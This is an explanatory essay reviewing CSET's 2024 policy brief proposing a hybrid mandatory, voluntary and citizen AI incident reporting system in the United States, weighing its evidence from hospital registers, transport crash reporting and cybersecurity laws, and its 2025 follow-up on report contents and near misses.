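# CSET's "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting" (2024)

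## What did the report propose, and why?

Incident reporting is the practice of recording what went wrong and sending the account to someone who can learn from it. Airlines, hospitals, factories and food producers have long done this, some by choice and some because the law requires it. The United States had no comparable system for artificial intelligence in March 2024, when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024). The policy brief proposed that the federal government write a single standard for AI incident reports. The government would require some organisations to report, invite others to do so, and accept reports from the public.

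Ren Bin Lee Dixon was an AI policy analyst, and Heather Frase, a senior fellow, led CSET's research on assessing AI systems. Frase also sat on the board of the Responsible AI Collaborative, the nonprofit behind the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public, volunteer-edited collection that she and Dixon both surveyed and used as evidence. She disclosed the seat in the brief's note on its authors. She has since left CSET, but the AIID's *About* page still listed her as a voting board member in 2026. The database's founder was among the brief's reviewers, CSET wrote one of the two main classification schemes that the database hosts, and the Digital Safety Research Institute's *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents* lists CSET among the organisations that make up the Collaborative. These ties don't make the figures suspect, since anyone can download the database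 and check them, but they are a reason to look closely at which collections Dixon and Frase treated as serious efforts. Their proposal does not particularly favour the AIID, since they call reporting by the public invaluable but insufficient, and a federal register could well overshadow a volunteer one.

### What counts as an incident, and who reports it

Following earlier CSET work, Dixon and Frase define an AI incident as an event in which someone or something suffers tangible or intangible harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. They included intangible harm because biased decisions are common and do as much damage, even though they may injure nobody physically. Their examples include the chatbot Tessa, which the National Eating Disorders Association took down after it reportedly gave harmful dieting advice, and a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly pushed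 down US share prices.

The Pentagon image only loosely fits the definition. As far as anyone knows, the image generator did what its user asked, and the harm came through people who believed the picture. Similar cases now make up much of the AIID. Of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026, the two largest groups in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) were scams and impersonation (27) and political influence operations (25). In many of these cases, no system malfunctioned, and a developer might never learn that anything had happened.

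The brief's definition of an incident excludes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The AIID's editors do count them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), which Frase co-wrote, gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The brief's chart of rising incidents therefore relies on a different definition from its own, which matters little for a chart but would matter a good deal in a statute.

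Dixon and Frase considered only reports that go to an independent outside body, such as a government agency, a professional association or an oversight board. They left out companies' bug trackers, help-desk tickets and customer complaints for the sake of accountability, because when a report goes back to the firm that built the system, nobody else learns from it. The drawback is that these internal records probably contain much of what is known about why AI systems fail. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, AIID founder McGregor (2026) observes that many companies already collect complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws, and argues that policy has made too little use of them.

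The report defines the three channels only briefly. *AI Incident Collection*, a shorter piece also by Frase and Dixon, describes the channels' strengths more fully.

Mandatory reporting legally requires organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. It produces consistent records and can obtain information that outsiders never see, including root-cause analyses, which investigate why an incident happened beyond its immediate trigger. However, it is slow to set up, because it needs legislation or formal policy, and hard to change afterwards. If the requirement is too broad, the agency receives more low-value reports than it can handle, and if it is too narrow, incidents outside its scope go unrecorded.

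Voluntary reporting covers incidents that fall outside the mandatory rules. Individuals and groups may report, with guidance on when and how, and the reporter is often someone who knows the system. But organisations can stay silent or leave out details when the facts embarrass them. McGregor adds that companies also have a legal reason to stay silent, because a plaintiff's lawyer would ask a court to make them hand over a detailed written record of harm.

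Citizen reporting comes from members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups. They can report without permission, and the harm does not have to fit a category set in law, so they are the most likely to notice a harm that nobody foresaw. Citizen reporting also gives people hurt by an AI system a way to put the harm on record. But the people reporting rarely know how the system caused the harm, and they focus on whatever is in the news.

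Frase and Dixon take a working example of combined mandatory and voluntary reporting from US banking. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks must file a fixed-format report on any cash transaction above $10,000. Criminals found ways to move money without triggering the report, and a later amendment added the suspicious activity report, which has free-text fields, room for pages of background and categories that the Treasury updates as new schemes appear. A bank must file one under certain conditions and may file one about anything else it finds suspicious. These reports are harder to analyse than the fixed-format ones but much better at catching new kinds of crime. The example is good evidence for pairing a rigid trigger with an open one, but it has no bearing on citizen reporting, because regulated banks file both kinds of report.

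### Two databases and a patchwork of laws

Dixon and Frase found four existing collections of AI incidents. One covers weaknesses in AI systems, another covers lawsuits, and the other two try to record AI incidents of every kind. The AIID, begun in 2018 and opened to the public in November 2020, held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents in September 2023. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), begun in June 2019, had more than 1,100 entries in July 2023. Both work mainly from media reports that the public submits and editors check.

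AIAAIC records controversies as well as incidents, so its larger total does not mean that it found twice as many incidents. The two collections also classify entries differently. AIAAIC sorts harms by whether they fall inside or outside the organisation that built or used the system, while the AIID offers one scheme, CSET's, for the type of harm and another for the technical cause of the failure. To combine the collections or check one against the other, someone would have to reclassify every entry by hand.

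CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* soon added a third general collection to the original two. This was the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The monitor processes news articles by computer, and in November 2026 the OECD listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in it. At about the same time, the newest entry on the front page of the AI Incident Database was number 1828. That serial number is only a rough guide to the database's total, but a tenfold gap between two catalogues of supposedly the same thing supports CSET's complaint about incompatible definitions better than anything in the brief.

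The AIID has more than tripled in size since the brief was published, but it remains a small operation. By July 2026, the site's *About* page credited its lead editor, Atherton, with 902 new incidents, more than half of all incident numbers issued, compared with 156 from all anonymous contributors combined. What the brief calls citizen reporting is in practice closer to one person monitoring the press. Atherton explains that a cluster of entries from Kosovo in mid-2026 appeared because election deepfakes there led him to search older local news, and he warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

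Money has come from donations and grants, including $100,000 that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, recommended for the Collaborative. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, also gives substantial support. Hosting costs jumped in December 2025, and in *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) appealed for sponsors among firms that sell AI governance and compliance services. The start-up Trustible leads the first group of sponsors. Sponsors get early access to the data and direct input into the database's development. Sponsorship may be the only realistic way to cover the costs, but a database funded this way is quite different from the independent public authority that Dixon and Frase had in mind.

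The report then surveyed government texts as they stood in early 2024. Several have since changed or disappeared.

| Jurisdiction | Text surveyed | Reporting provisions | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI | Service providers report violations to the authorities and give the public a way to complain | Already in force when the brief appeared |
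| European Union | The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act | Developers of high-risk systems report serious incidents and malfunctions immediately or within 15 days | Became law in 2024, with a duty to report serious incidents |
| Brazil | Bill 2338 of 2023 | Providers and operators report severe incidents, such as those that endanger life, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights | The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house |
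| Canada | The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27 of 2022 | Those responsible for high-impact systems notify the ministry of substantial harm, or of a significant likelihood of it | Died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended |
| United States | Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 | Federal bodies collect incidents in healthcare and intellectual property; no general duty on companies | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

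The other American documents were weaker still. A federal advisory committee recommended a pilot scheme that would refer the most serious incidents to existing regulators. Dixon and Frase objected that incidents could fall outside those regulators' remits, and that the committee's focus on death, injury and damage left out discrimination. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework was voluntary, as were the promises seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, and neither called for incidents to be reported to an outside body.

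"An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting" found that China was the only foreign country to have given the public a channel for reporting. China's rules concentrated on illegal activity and rule-breaking, so reports of an attack on a model or a newly found weakness might never reach the authorities. The report also found that no country had explained how its various bodies would keep comparable records. It nonetheless described a growing consensus in favour of reporting. That was a generous reading, because only one set of rules was in force and the other three were drafts, and it looks more generous now that the Canadian bill has failed.

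### Four recommendations

The first and largest recommendation is the hybrid framework, which Dixon and Frase call "federated". In it, one central authority, presumably the federal government, prescribes minimum requirements, and agencies and private bodies adapt and apply them. This would create a national standard with room for local additions. The word "federated" usually describes a looser arrangement, in which independent members pool what they have. McGregor uses it that way when he writes that the AIID's founders hoped for a federated ecosystem in which companies and governments would each collect incidents and share them, and that eight years on it has not materialised.

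Under that standard, "relevant AI actors" would have to promptly report covered incidents, meaning those that fall within the legal duty. The word "relevant" matters a great deal because the report's definition of an AI actor, taken from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, includes everyone from programmers and universities to end users. Voluntary reports would capture incidents outside the legal duty, with lower compliance costs, and the report suggested that offering this option might also reduce industry's resistance to mandatory reporting. The report called for the citizen channel to be easy to access, with particular attention to the groups that biased systems hurt most, and for those groups to have a say in its design.

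The second recommendation is a standard classification system. Everyone who reports would disclose the same core information, with allowances for matters such as medical privacy, and analysts could build a common scheme of harms on top of it. Existing schemes have left many incidents unlabelled. Paeth and colleagues found in 2024 that of more than 750 incidents in the AIID, 214 had labels under CSET's harm scheme and 188 under the scheme for technical causes. Automation has since made labelling easier. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* page describes a language model that rates every AIID incident for severity in 13 categories of harm, ten of them from CSET's scheme. But a model can only classify what a news story contained, and the MIT team warns of sampling bias in the underlying reports. This is why CSET's paper emphasizes what reporters must disclose.

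Third, "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting" called for an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, find the root cause and recommend safety measures. The model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents and can recommend changes but not require them. The proposal would add one requirement, that developers and users of AI design their systems so that investigators could examine them. The report left the definition of "significant" to whoever writes the classification.

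The last and most tentative recommendation is that governments explore automated data collection, modeled on aircraft flight recorders. A similar device for AI might save details of the system's surroundings and a snapshot of the model's technical data at the moment of an incident. Dixon and Frase expected companies to worry about trade secrets and security, and they presented the idea as a supplement to reports. CSET's own summary instead describes a tool for extracting and processing information from incident reports. A recorder would be harder to build than such a tool but more valuable, because it would preserve evidence that would otherwise be lost, while the tool would only save clerical work.

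### The argument in parts

Dixon and Frase presented their reasoning as four lessons from other fields. As premises and a conclusion it runs roughly like this:

1. People who collect and study records of harm can find its causes and make it less likely to recur.
2. Any single channel misses incidents. Volunteers hold back, a legal duty reaches only what its drafters foresaw, and the public seldom knows why a system failed.
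3. The gaps fall in different places, so three channels together leave fewer of them than one does.
4. AI cuts across sectors and borders, and analysts cannot pool records that each agency or state keeps in its own form. A central authority has to set the form.
5. Reports alone seldom establish root causes. An independent investigator can.
6. AI is enough like healthcare, transport and cybersecurity for their experience to carry over.
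7. Existing American efforts will not grow into such a system by themselves.

Therefore the federal government should set one minimum standard, run all three channels under it, and create a body to investigate the worst cases.

"An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting" draws evidence from three other sectors, most of it about mandatory reporting. A mandatory hospital register recorded far more than a voluntary one, crash reports multiplied after a federal order, and several new rules required cyberattacks to be reported. None of this evidence compares a hybrid system with a purely mandatory one. The paper concludes that the three sectors provide "a compelling argument for implementing a federated mandatory incident reporting system", but it also recommends voluntary and citizen reporting, on the grounds that a hybrid would improve the data and that the public may catch unexpected incidents.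 The case for adding those two channels rests mostly on reasoning, chiefly that AI is trained under controlled conditions and then used under different ones. That is plausible, and the bank reports lend it some support, but it is still an inference.

"An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting" slightly overstates the case for standardisation. One of its lessons is headed "Inconsistent data creates meaningless data", yet an earlier piece by the same authors praised the suspicious activity report because its untidy contents were more meaningful than the neat form it supplemented. Requiring a common set of facts and allowing free text around them would probably satisfy both positions. The report also doesn't defend its comparison of AI with the three sectors. It chose them as high-risk fields with established reporting systems, but it also stresses that AI is a general-purpose technology,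 which commercial aviation is not.

"An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting" also argues for building the reporting system while the stakes are fairly low, rather than after a disaster. Public opinion turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI was already rising, from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. The paper also predicts that the system would calm the public, though a national register of AI harms could as easily alarm people.

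Dixon and Frase left the system's design to a follow-up paper, which CSET published in 2025. The 2024 brief doesn't settle which incidents must be reported, how to classify them, what data to collect, or who may see and use it. Those choices determine how large the system would be. A reporting duty on every business that runs a chatbot, or on only half a dozen laboratories, would fit the proposal.

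## Do hospitals, transport and cybersecurity support the case?

Most of the numbers behind the proposal come from American hospitals, and the most striking come from New York, which has required its hospitals to report adverse events since 1985. The state's current register, the New York Patient Occurrence Reporting and Tracking System (NYPORTS), began in 1998. Hospitals fill in standard forms online, and for serious events they must tell the state within 24 hours and finish a root-cause analysis within 30 days, as Faltz, Morley and colleagues explain in *The New York Model*.

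### New York's hospital register

Dixon and Frase compare NYPORTS with the voluntary scheme of the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. NYPORTS recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, about 63 times the 176 reported to the Joint Commission from New York over a similar period. The figures come from a 2005 chapter by Flink, Chevalier and colleagues, *Lessons Learned from the Evolution of Mandatory Adverse Event Reporting Systems*. Most of its authors worked for the health department that runs NYPORTS.

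The two schemes covered different events. The Joint Commission asked for reports of "sentinel events", those that end in death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. NYPORTS covers 54 categories of occurrence, according to *State Reporting*, a workshop summary from AHRQ, the federal agency for healthcare research. The largest category in 2001 was unplanned operations or returns to the operating room, with 35 percent of all records. The New York State Department of Health's *New York Patient Occurrence Reporting and Tracking System Report* for 2002 to 2004 warns that medical errors make up only a small share of the total.

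The 11,028 can't be the full count of reports, because hospitals filed 28,706 in 2001 alone and more than 30,000 in each of the next three years. A figure of roughly 2,000 a year looks more like the number of serious occurrences, which require a root-cause analysis. Those are fairly close to sentinel events, so the ratio most likely compares roughly similar events.

The voluntary scheme received few reports from hospitals anywhere in the country, so New York's were not unusually secretive. In the trade article *Once more, with feeling*, the Joint Commission's president said it received about 400 cases a year nationwide. At that rate, New York's 176 cases over about six years were about 7 percent of the national total, close to the state's share of the American population.

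Dixon and Frase also credit the register with making surgery safer. New York analysed reports of operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body and issued new protocols in 2001. Such events then fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. Both years come after the protocols, so the figures don't compare surgery before and after the change. The drop could also be due to chance. If each of the 42 events had been equally likely to happen in either year, a split at least this uneven would occur 28 percent of the time.

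Later counts, however, rose. Faltz and colleagues report 9 wrong-patient or wrong-site operations in 2003, 21 in 2004 and 22 in 2005, and they state at the start of their paper that the data had not yet shown a reduction. Their 2003 figure is about half of the 17 in the brief, perhaps because the two publications defined the category differently. Flink, the first author of the earlier chapter, also co-wrote this paper. In January 2006, after a serious wrong-side operation the year before, the state convened a 21-person panel to strengthen the 2001 guidance.

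The rise in reports doesn't prove that surgery got worse, since hospitals may have become better at reporting. The totals in an AI incident register would have the same limitation, because a rise could reflect more harm or more willingness to report it.

The detail in the reports was more useful than the totals. The panel drew on 254 root-cause analyses, including 202 from a broader category of botched invasive procedures. Of those 202 cases, 127 had happened outside the operating room, most often in radiology. The new protocol went well beyond surgery itself to cover scheduling, consent forms and the orientation of X-ray images. This is good evidence that an authority can learn from compulsory reports when they include causes. Faltz and colleagues had no results yet on whether the protocol reduced errors.

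### How much a legal duty brings in

Hospitals often ignored their duty to report or did not know about it. In 2001 the New York State Department of Health used discharge records to find events that hospitals in a federally funded project should have reported. The department showed the hospitals what they had missed, told them to improve their searches, and then measured their reporting again.

| Event | Reported, January to May 2001 | Reported, June to December 2001 |
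|---|---|---|
| Blood clots in the lungs or deep veins | 16 of 67 (24%) | 113 of 128 (88%) |
| Heart attacks unrelated to a heart procedure | 11 of 38 (29%) | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| Wound infections after surgery | 5 of 43 (12%) | 38 of 46 (83%) |

Overall, reporting rose from 22 percent to 79 percent under the same law because somebody had checked. These hospitals knew that officials were watching, so reporting rates in the rest of the state were probably lower than the later figures.

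The problem went well beyond those hospitals. *Using administrative data to improve compliance with mandatory state event reporting* (2002) found that reporting rates in the register's first full year varied widely between hospitals in ways that their mix of patients did not explain. Early in 2001 the state ordered every hospital to search the previous two years for unreported events, and allowed a limited time to file them without penalty. Eight years later, New York City's comptroller still found that the city's hospitals reported far fewer events per discharge (Thompson, 2009, *The High Costs of Weak Compliance*).

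State reporting systems for hospitals had a worse record. The inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG) examined harm to Medicare patients discharged from hospitals in October 2008, and published the reporting results in 2012 as *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems*. About 60 percent of the events happened in states with reporting systems, but only 12 percent met the state's criteria for a report, and hospitals reported just 1 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospitals report only 1% of patient harm events*. The underlying numbers are small, with 3 reports out of 35 events that the law covered, according to O'Reilly (2012) in *Most hospital adverse events not reported to state systems*. Six of the unreported events were deaths.

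According to the inspector general, events went unreported mainly because staff often did not recognise them as something they had to report. The office found similar underreporting in 2025, in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. A companion study found that hospitals had failed to record about half of harm events even in their own systems.

New York's ratio of 63 to one therefore shows that a duty to report brings in far more reports than an accreditor's invitation does, but not that it brings in most incidents. Checking for missing reports would be harder for AI. New York could compare its register with a database of every hospital stay in the state, but no equivalent list of AI outputs exists outside the companies that run the systems.

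### Hospitals' voluntary schemes

Dixon and Frase criticise voluntary reporting more harshly than their sources justify. They compare the "103 registered providers" in the federal Patient Safety Organization programme with the country's 6,129 hospitals, which would put participation below 2 percent. But their endnote for the 103 cites a government list of Patient Safety Organizations, which collect and analyse reports and can each serve many hospitals. More than half of general acute-care hospitals took part in the programme, according to HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019).

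With that correction, the evidence supports a common format more than it supports mandatory reporting. Hospitals had joined in large numbers, but much of what they reported never reached the national database. The HHS OIG study also found that 31 of 74 organisations could not contribute to the database because they did not use its common format. In 2025 the inspector general concluded, in *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, that the scheme had fallen short as a means of national learning, but warned that insisting on the format might slow the database's progress.

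In their conclusion, Dixon and Frase write that places with mandatory reporting have seen more reports, a better safety culture and significantly fewer adverse events. They cite two studies, but neither tested a legal duty to report to an outside body, and if anything the two support voluntary reporting. Hutchinson and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting*, studied England's national system when reporting to it was voluntary. Hospitals that reported more also scored better on safety culture, but the study found no link between reporting and death rates. Ramírez and colleagues (2018) evaluated one hospital's internal scheme, in which its own clinical safety leaders analysed the reports. Dixon and Frase exclude internal schemes from their definition of incident reporting.

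A voluntary system can work very well when the people reporting have little to fear. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which reviews nine safety-critical industries, cites an estimate that the Federal Aviation Administration's systems capture 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, and most of that reporting is voluntary. A bird strike is seldom anyone's fault, whereas a hospital that told the Joint Commission about a fatal mistake was admitting it to the body that decided on its accreditation. An AI company whose product has hurt someone is much closer to the hospital's position than the pilot's, so the brief's pessimism about voluntary reports from companies is probably right, even though the figure of 103 is wrong.

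### Transport

In the United States, separate agencies investigate transport accidents and regulate vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the brief's model for an AI investigator, can only recommend changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, and can order recalls and require companies to hand over data. This separation lets the NTSB criticise rules it did not write. NHTSA also takes complaints from drivers through its website, while aviation staff have a separate confidential reporting system.

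The NTSB routinely investigates civil aviation accidents but selects only a small number of road crashes, although Dixon and Frase describe all significant accidents, on highways as well as in the air, as going to the board. AI harms look more like road crashes because they are numerous, scattered and mostly small. An AI investigation board would also have to select its cases and leave the great majority to other bodies.

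The NTSB may well have saved many lives, and few people in aviation would doubt it, but the brief assumes this benefit without measuring it. Its main evidence is the board's Most Wanted List, which called for measures such as a ban on using personal electronic devices while driving. Such a list consists largely of advice that others have not yet taken, so it is weak evidence of what the board's investigations have achieved.

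In 2021 NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver-assistance systems. Dixon and Frase compare the 42 crashes that NHTSA investigated between 2016 and 2021 with the 522 it recorded after the order, and they attribute the increase largely to mandatory reporting.

However, NHTSA chose to investigate the 42 crashes, whereas companies were required to report the 522. A proper comparison would require the number of crashes that companies knew about before the order, which is missing. The two totals also cover different technologies. The 42 crashes probably involved driver assistance, in which a human still drives, while the 522 include 392 crashes of that kind and 130 involving automated driving systems.

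Dixon and Frase also get the dates wrong. They give the period for the 522 reports as July 2021 to May 2023, but the two NHTSA summaries they cite are from June 2022, and the data stop in May 2022. This mistake weakens their own case, because 522 reports in about ten months is more than twice the monthly rate that their dates imply. The order plainly gave the regulator a stream of information that it had not had before, but the figures can't show how much of it was new knowledge or whether it made driving safer.

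NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order in 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and a driver-assistance crash no longer counts just because a vehicle was towed. Any difference between totals from before and after the change will partly reflect the new rules.

### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the brief cites new laws and rules but no results from them. Federal agencies must report incidents within one hour, banks within 36 hours and credit unions within 72. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to disclose breaches. The broadest measure is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

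This shows that American policymakers had come to favour mandatory reporting, but not that they were right, since much of the regime did not yet exist. When Dixon and Frase cited CIRCIA as a model, no company had filed a compulsory report under it, because its reporting duties depend on a final rule. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, a month after the brief appeared, then missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026.

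"An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting" also says that cybersecurity, unlike healthcare, has "clear policies and standardized rules". Its own list suggests otherwise, since it contains several deadlines and several recipients. A bank that also counts as critical infrastructure could owe separate reports on one attack. This is much the same patchwork that the paper criticises among the states' hospital systems.

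Better evidence was available from data breach notification laws, an older kind of cyber law. Every American state requires companies to tell people when a breach has exposed their data, but only some also require a report to the state's attorney general. States adopted these provisions at different times, which let Aniket Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023), compare identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission in states that had adopted a provision with those in a weighted average of states that had not. Requiring companies to notify the attorney general cut complaints by 10.1 percent, while requiring them to notify only consumers had little effect.

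This is the only result from the three sectors that links a legal duty to report to an outside authority with less harm to the public, and the brief doesn't include it. However, complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, and the benefit probably came from companies spending more on security once a regulator would hear of their failures. Dixon and Frase stress a different benefit, which comes from studying the reports. Kesari also found that laws without an exemption for low-risk breaches raised complaints by about 4 percent. A duty to report AI incidents could plausibly help in the same way, but the finding favours a duty that exempts low-risk incidents.

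### What survives of the four lessons

The brief's first lesson is that no single channel is enough. The hospital figures support this more evenly than Dixon and Frase intended, because the compulsory systems also missed most events. There is also some direct evidence that extra channels help. In the wildlife-strike records that Wei and Heim discuss, at least ten other systems supplemented the main one. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of all reports and added information to another 7 percent. In an emergency-room study that they cite, staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients and their families also helped. This is the closest any of these fields comes to supporting the citizen channel.

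Voluntary and compulsory systems also receive reports of different events. In Japan, hospital staff use voluntary internal systems mostly for near misses and minor cases, while the compulsory national system handles only deaths, according to *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting*. A country with only the compulsory system would learn little about near misses.

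New York's medication errors support independent investigation more strongly than the brief's account of the NTSB does. Hospitals there investigated their own errors, and a state panel reviewed 53 of their analyses. Several had found that nurses misread a dose in milligrams as millilitres. The more expert hospitals began to supply all liquid medicines in single doses. Others did so only for the drug in question, or added a sticker with an instruction to check the strength. The panel criticised these hospitals for fixing the particular situation but not the system. An AI company investigating its own model could easily do the same by blocking only the prompt that caused the incident.

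The lesson about inconsistent data holds up best. More than half the states built compulsory systems around the nonprofit National Quality Forum's list of serious events. Some adopted the list word for word, some added or removed events, and some wrote their own. States also ask for different facts about the event and the patient, and hospitals may report to several agencies that keep separate tallies, as Fierce Healthcare's *HHS reports adverse event reporting not consistent* describes. Definitions differ even between hospitals, so an event that one must report may not count at another, as the inspector general stressed in remarks quoted by TechTarget. Nobody can combine such records into a national total. This is a good reason to agree on a common definition of an AI incident before fifty states write their own, and it is the brief's best support for a central standard.

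A common definition would still not make the totals comparable. All of New York's hospitals work under the same law and manual, but in 2004 those in the Finger Lakes region reported 1,745 events per 100,000 discharges, while those in New York City reported 953. The New York State Department of Health thought underreporting explained most of the gap.

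## Who should report which incidents, and to whom?

In 2024 Dixon and Frase left open who would have to report, which incidents they would have to report, and what a report should contain. Their follow-up, *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime*, which CSET published in January 2025, sets out the contents of a report in detail and gives a broad answer on which incidents count, but has little on who must report them.

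### What goes into a report

For the follow-up, Dixon and Frase compared fourteen databases, taxonomies and policy documents about AI with seven reporting systems from transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. None of the AI sources included everything the two were looking for. The other seven systems covered near misses and the safeguards in place when something went wrong more thoroughly, so Dixon and Frase added both to the template.

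| Component | What the reporter supplies |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident or near miss |
| Type of harm | Physical, environmental, economic, reputational, psychological, or harm to the public interest or to human rights |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical factors, such as a malfunction or poisoned data, and other factors, such as weak governance, misuse or deliberate abuse |
| Severity | How acute, long and frequent the harm was, how many people it reached, whether it fell harder on one group, whether anyone can put it right, and whether people could challenge or opt out of the system's output |
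| Technical information | A system card, a model card and a datasheet, which are standard documents describing the system, the model and the training data |
| Context | Purpose, sector, dates, place, the reporter's identity where the rules require it, and existing safeguards |
| Those involved | The provider, operator and deployer, and the people affected, including whether they were users |
| Response | Steps taken afterwards, such as shutting the system down |
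| Ethical impact | An assessment under a UNESCO or OECD scheme |

Companies would complete the whole form for mandatory reports and could skip fields in voluntary ones. Members of the public would fill out a short version covering what happened, which system was involved and the circumstances. Some facts would come out only later, and Dixon and Frase again recommend an independent investigator to find them. They put off designing a severity scale.

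The follow-up uses the OECD's definition of an incident, which counts harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly". The 2024 brief had required a direct link. The fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon fit the earlier definition awkwardly but clearly meets the new one, and Dixon and Frase use it as their example. The new definition also makes the category much larger, since it counts every fraud that someone commits with a chatbot's help as indirect harm.

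The template's technical fields are its weakest part. Model cards and datasheets describe a system as its maker released it, but they don't record what it did during the incident. The flight recorder that Dixon and Frase suggested in 2024 would have done that, but the template has no separate field for logs. The gap has grown with the spread of AI agents, which use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. In *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, including Frase, drew on 23 experts to list what a report on a compromised agent needs, such as the agent's memory, tool use, level of autonomy and message history. The paper is about attacks on agents, though they think the same description could be used when an agent causes the harm itself.

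No single organisation is likely to hold all of this information. A clinic that licenses a chatbot knows its patients and how it responded to the incident but has probably never seen the training data, while the developer has the data but may not know that anyone was harmed. A general duty on "AI actors" would let each assume the other had reported, so a workable rule would have to specify which parts of the form each must complete.

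### Near misses

The follow-up adds near misses to the definition and would make reporting them compulsory. Dixon and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction. They exclude hazards (unsafe conditions that have not yet led to any event) from the compulsory system because the number of reports could overwhelm it.

Near misses have the same causes as accidents but are far more common. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. Unlike an accident report, a near-miss report also shows which safeguard worked.

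Mandatory reporting of near misses is harder to defend. Wei and Heim found that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, and that the literature agrees people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. An authority would also struggle to enforce the duty, because a near miss leaves no victim to complain and often no trace outside the company. The definition of a near miss is a further problem for AI, because it covers harm that somebody or something "intercepted". Chatbot companies run automatic filters that block dangerous answers. Under a literal reading, every serious block could be a reportable near miss, and a large provider would constantly file reports about safeguards that worked. Regulators would need a narrower test, such as whether the danger got past every planned safeguard and only luck prevented harm.

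In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that definitions of an AI incident still differ on whether unrealised harm counts, and that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses.

### A wide net or a narrow one

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three senior academics for advice on governing the most capable AI models. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that incident reporting start with a tightly defined set of harms and widen after regular reviews. Dixon and Frase would instead start with a broad scope and let regulators refine it once they had more data.

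The California Report also endorses a hybrid, citing the 2024 brief and an earlier CSET piece by Frase for the claim that combining mandatory and voluntary reporting yields the most evidence. It cites the follow-up for the list of choices that any reporting system has to make. The endorsement is good evidence of CSET's influence but adds little to the argument, because the claim rests on CSET's own work. Helen Toner of CSET reviewed drafts of both reports. The California version of the hybrid is smaller, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. The California Report presents the portal of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, as a successful example of accepting both kinds of report, but it gives no results.

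The case for a narrow start is mostly about noise and money. Bommasani and colleagues warn that over-inclusive criteria have made useful reports hard to find in other fields. New York's hospital register, where medical errors are a small share of the entries, supports this. They also cite an estimate that handling compulsory cyber reports will cost CISA billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to exceed the cost. A narrow law can also be broadened later, as California has done by amending its data breach law several times to cover more kinds of information.

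However, companies can exploit a narrow reporting trigger until it is changed. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then did not report these breaches even when the thieves had taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1 percent fewer complaints about data breaches, according to Kesari's study, which Wei and Heim discuss. Carmakers used similar tactics when federal rules were vague about which defect documents they had to hand over. One denied that a problem was a safety matter and later recalled vehicles for it. Both cases support precise drafting more than a wide scope, since a vague, broad duty would have been just as easy to evade.

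A more serious objection is that a short list of incidents that must be reported tends to consist of deaths, injuries and large losses. Dixon and Frase criticised the federal advisory committee's proposal for the same bias. Voluntary reports could in principle cover other harms, but a person whom a hiring system rejects unfairly rarely knows that software made the decision, let alone that it treated others differently. Exposing discrimination therefore depends on mandatory reporting more than exposing most other harms does, and even a short list should include at least the most serious discrimination.

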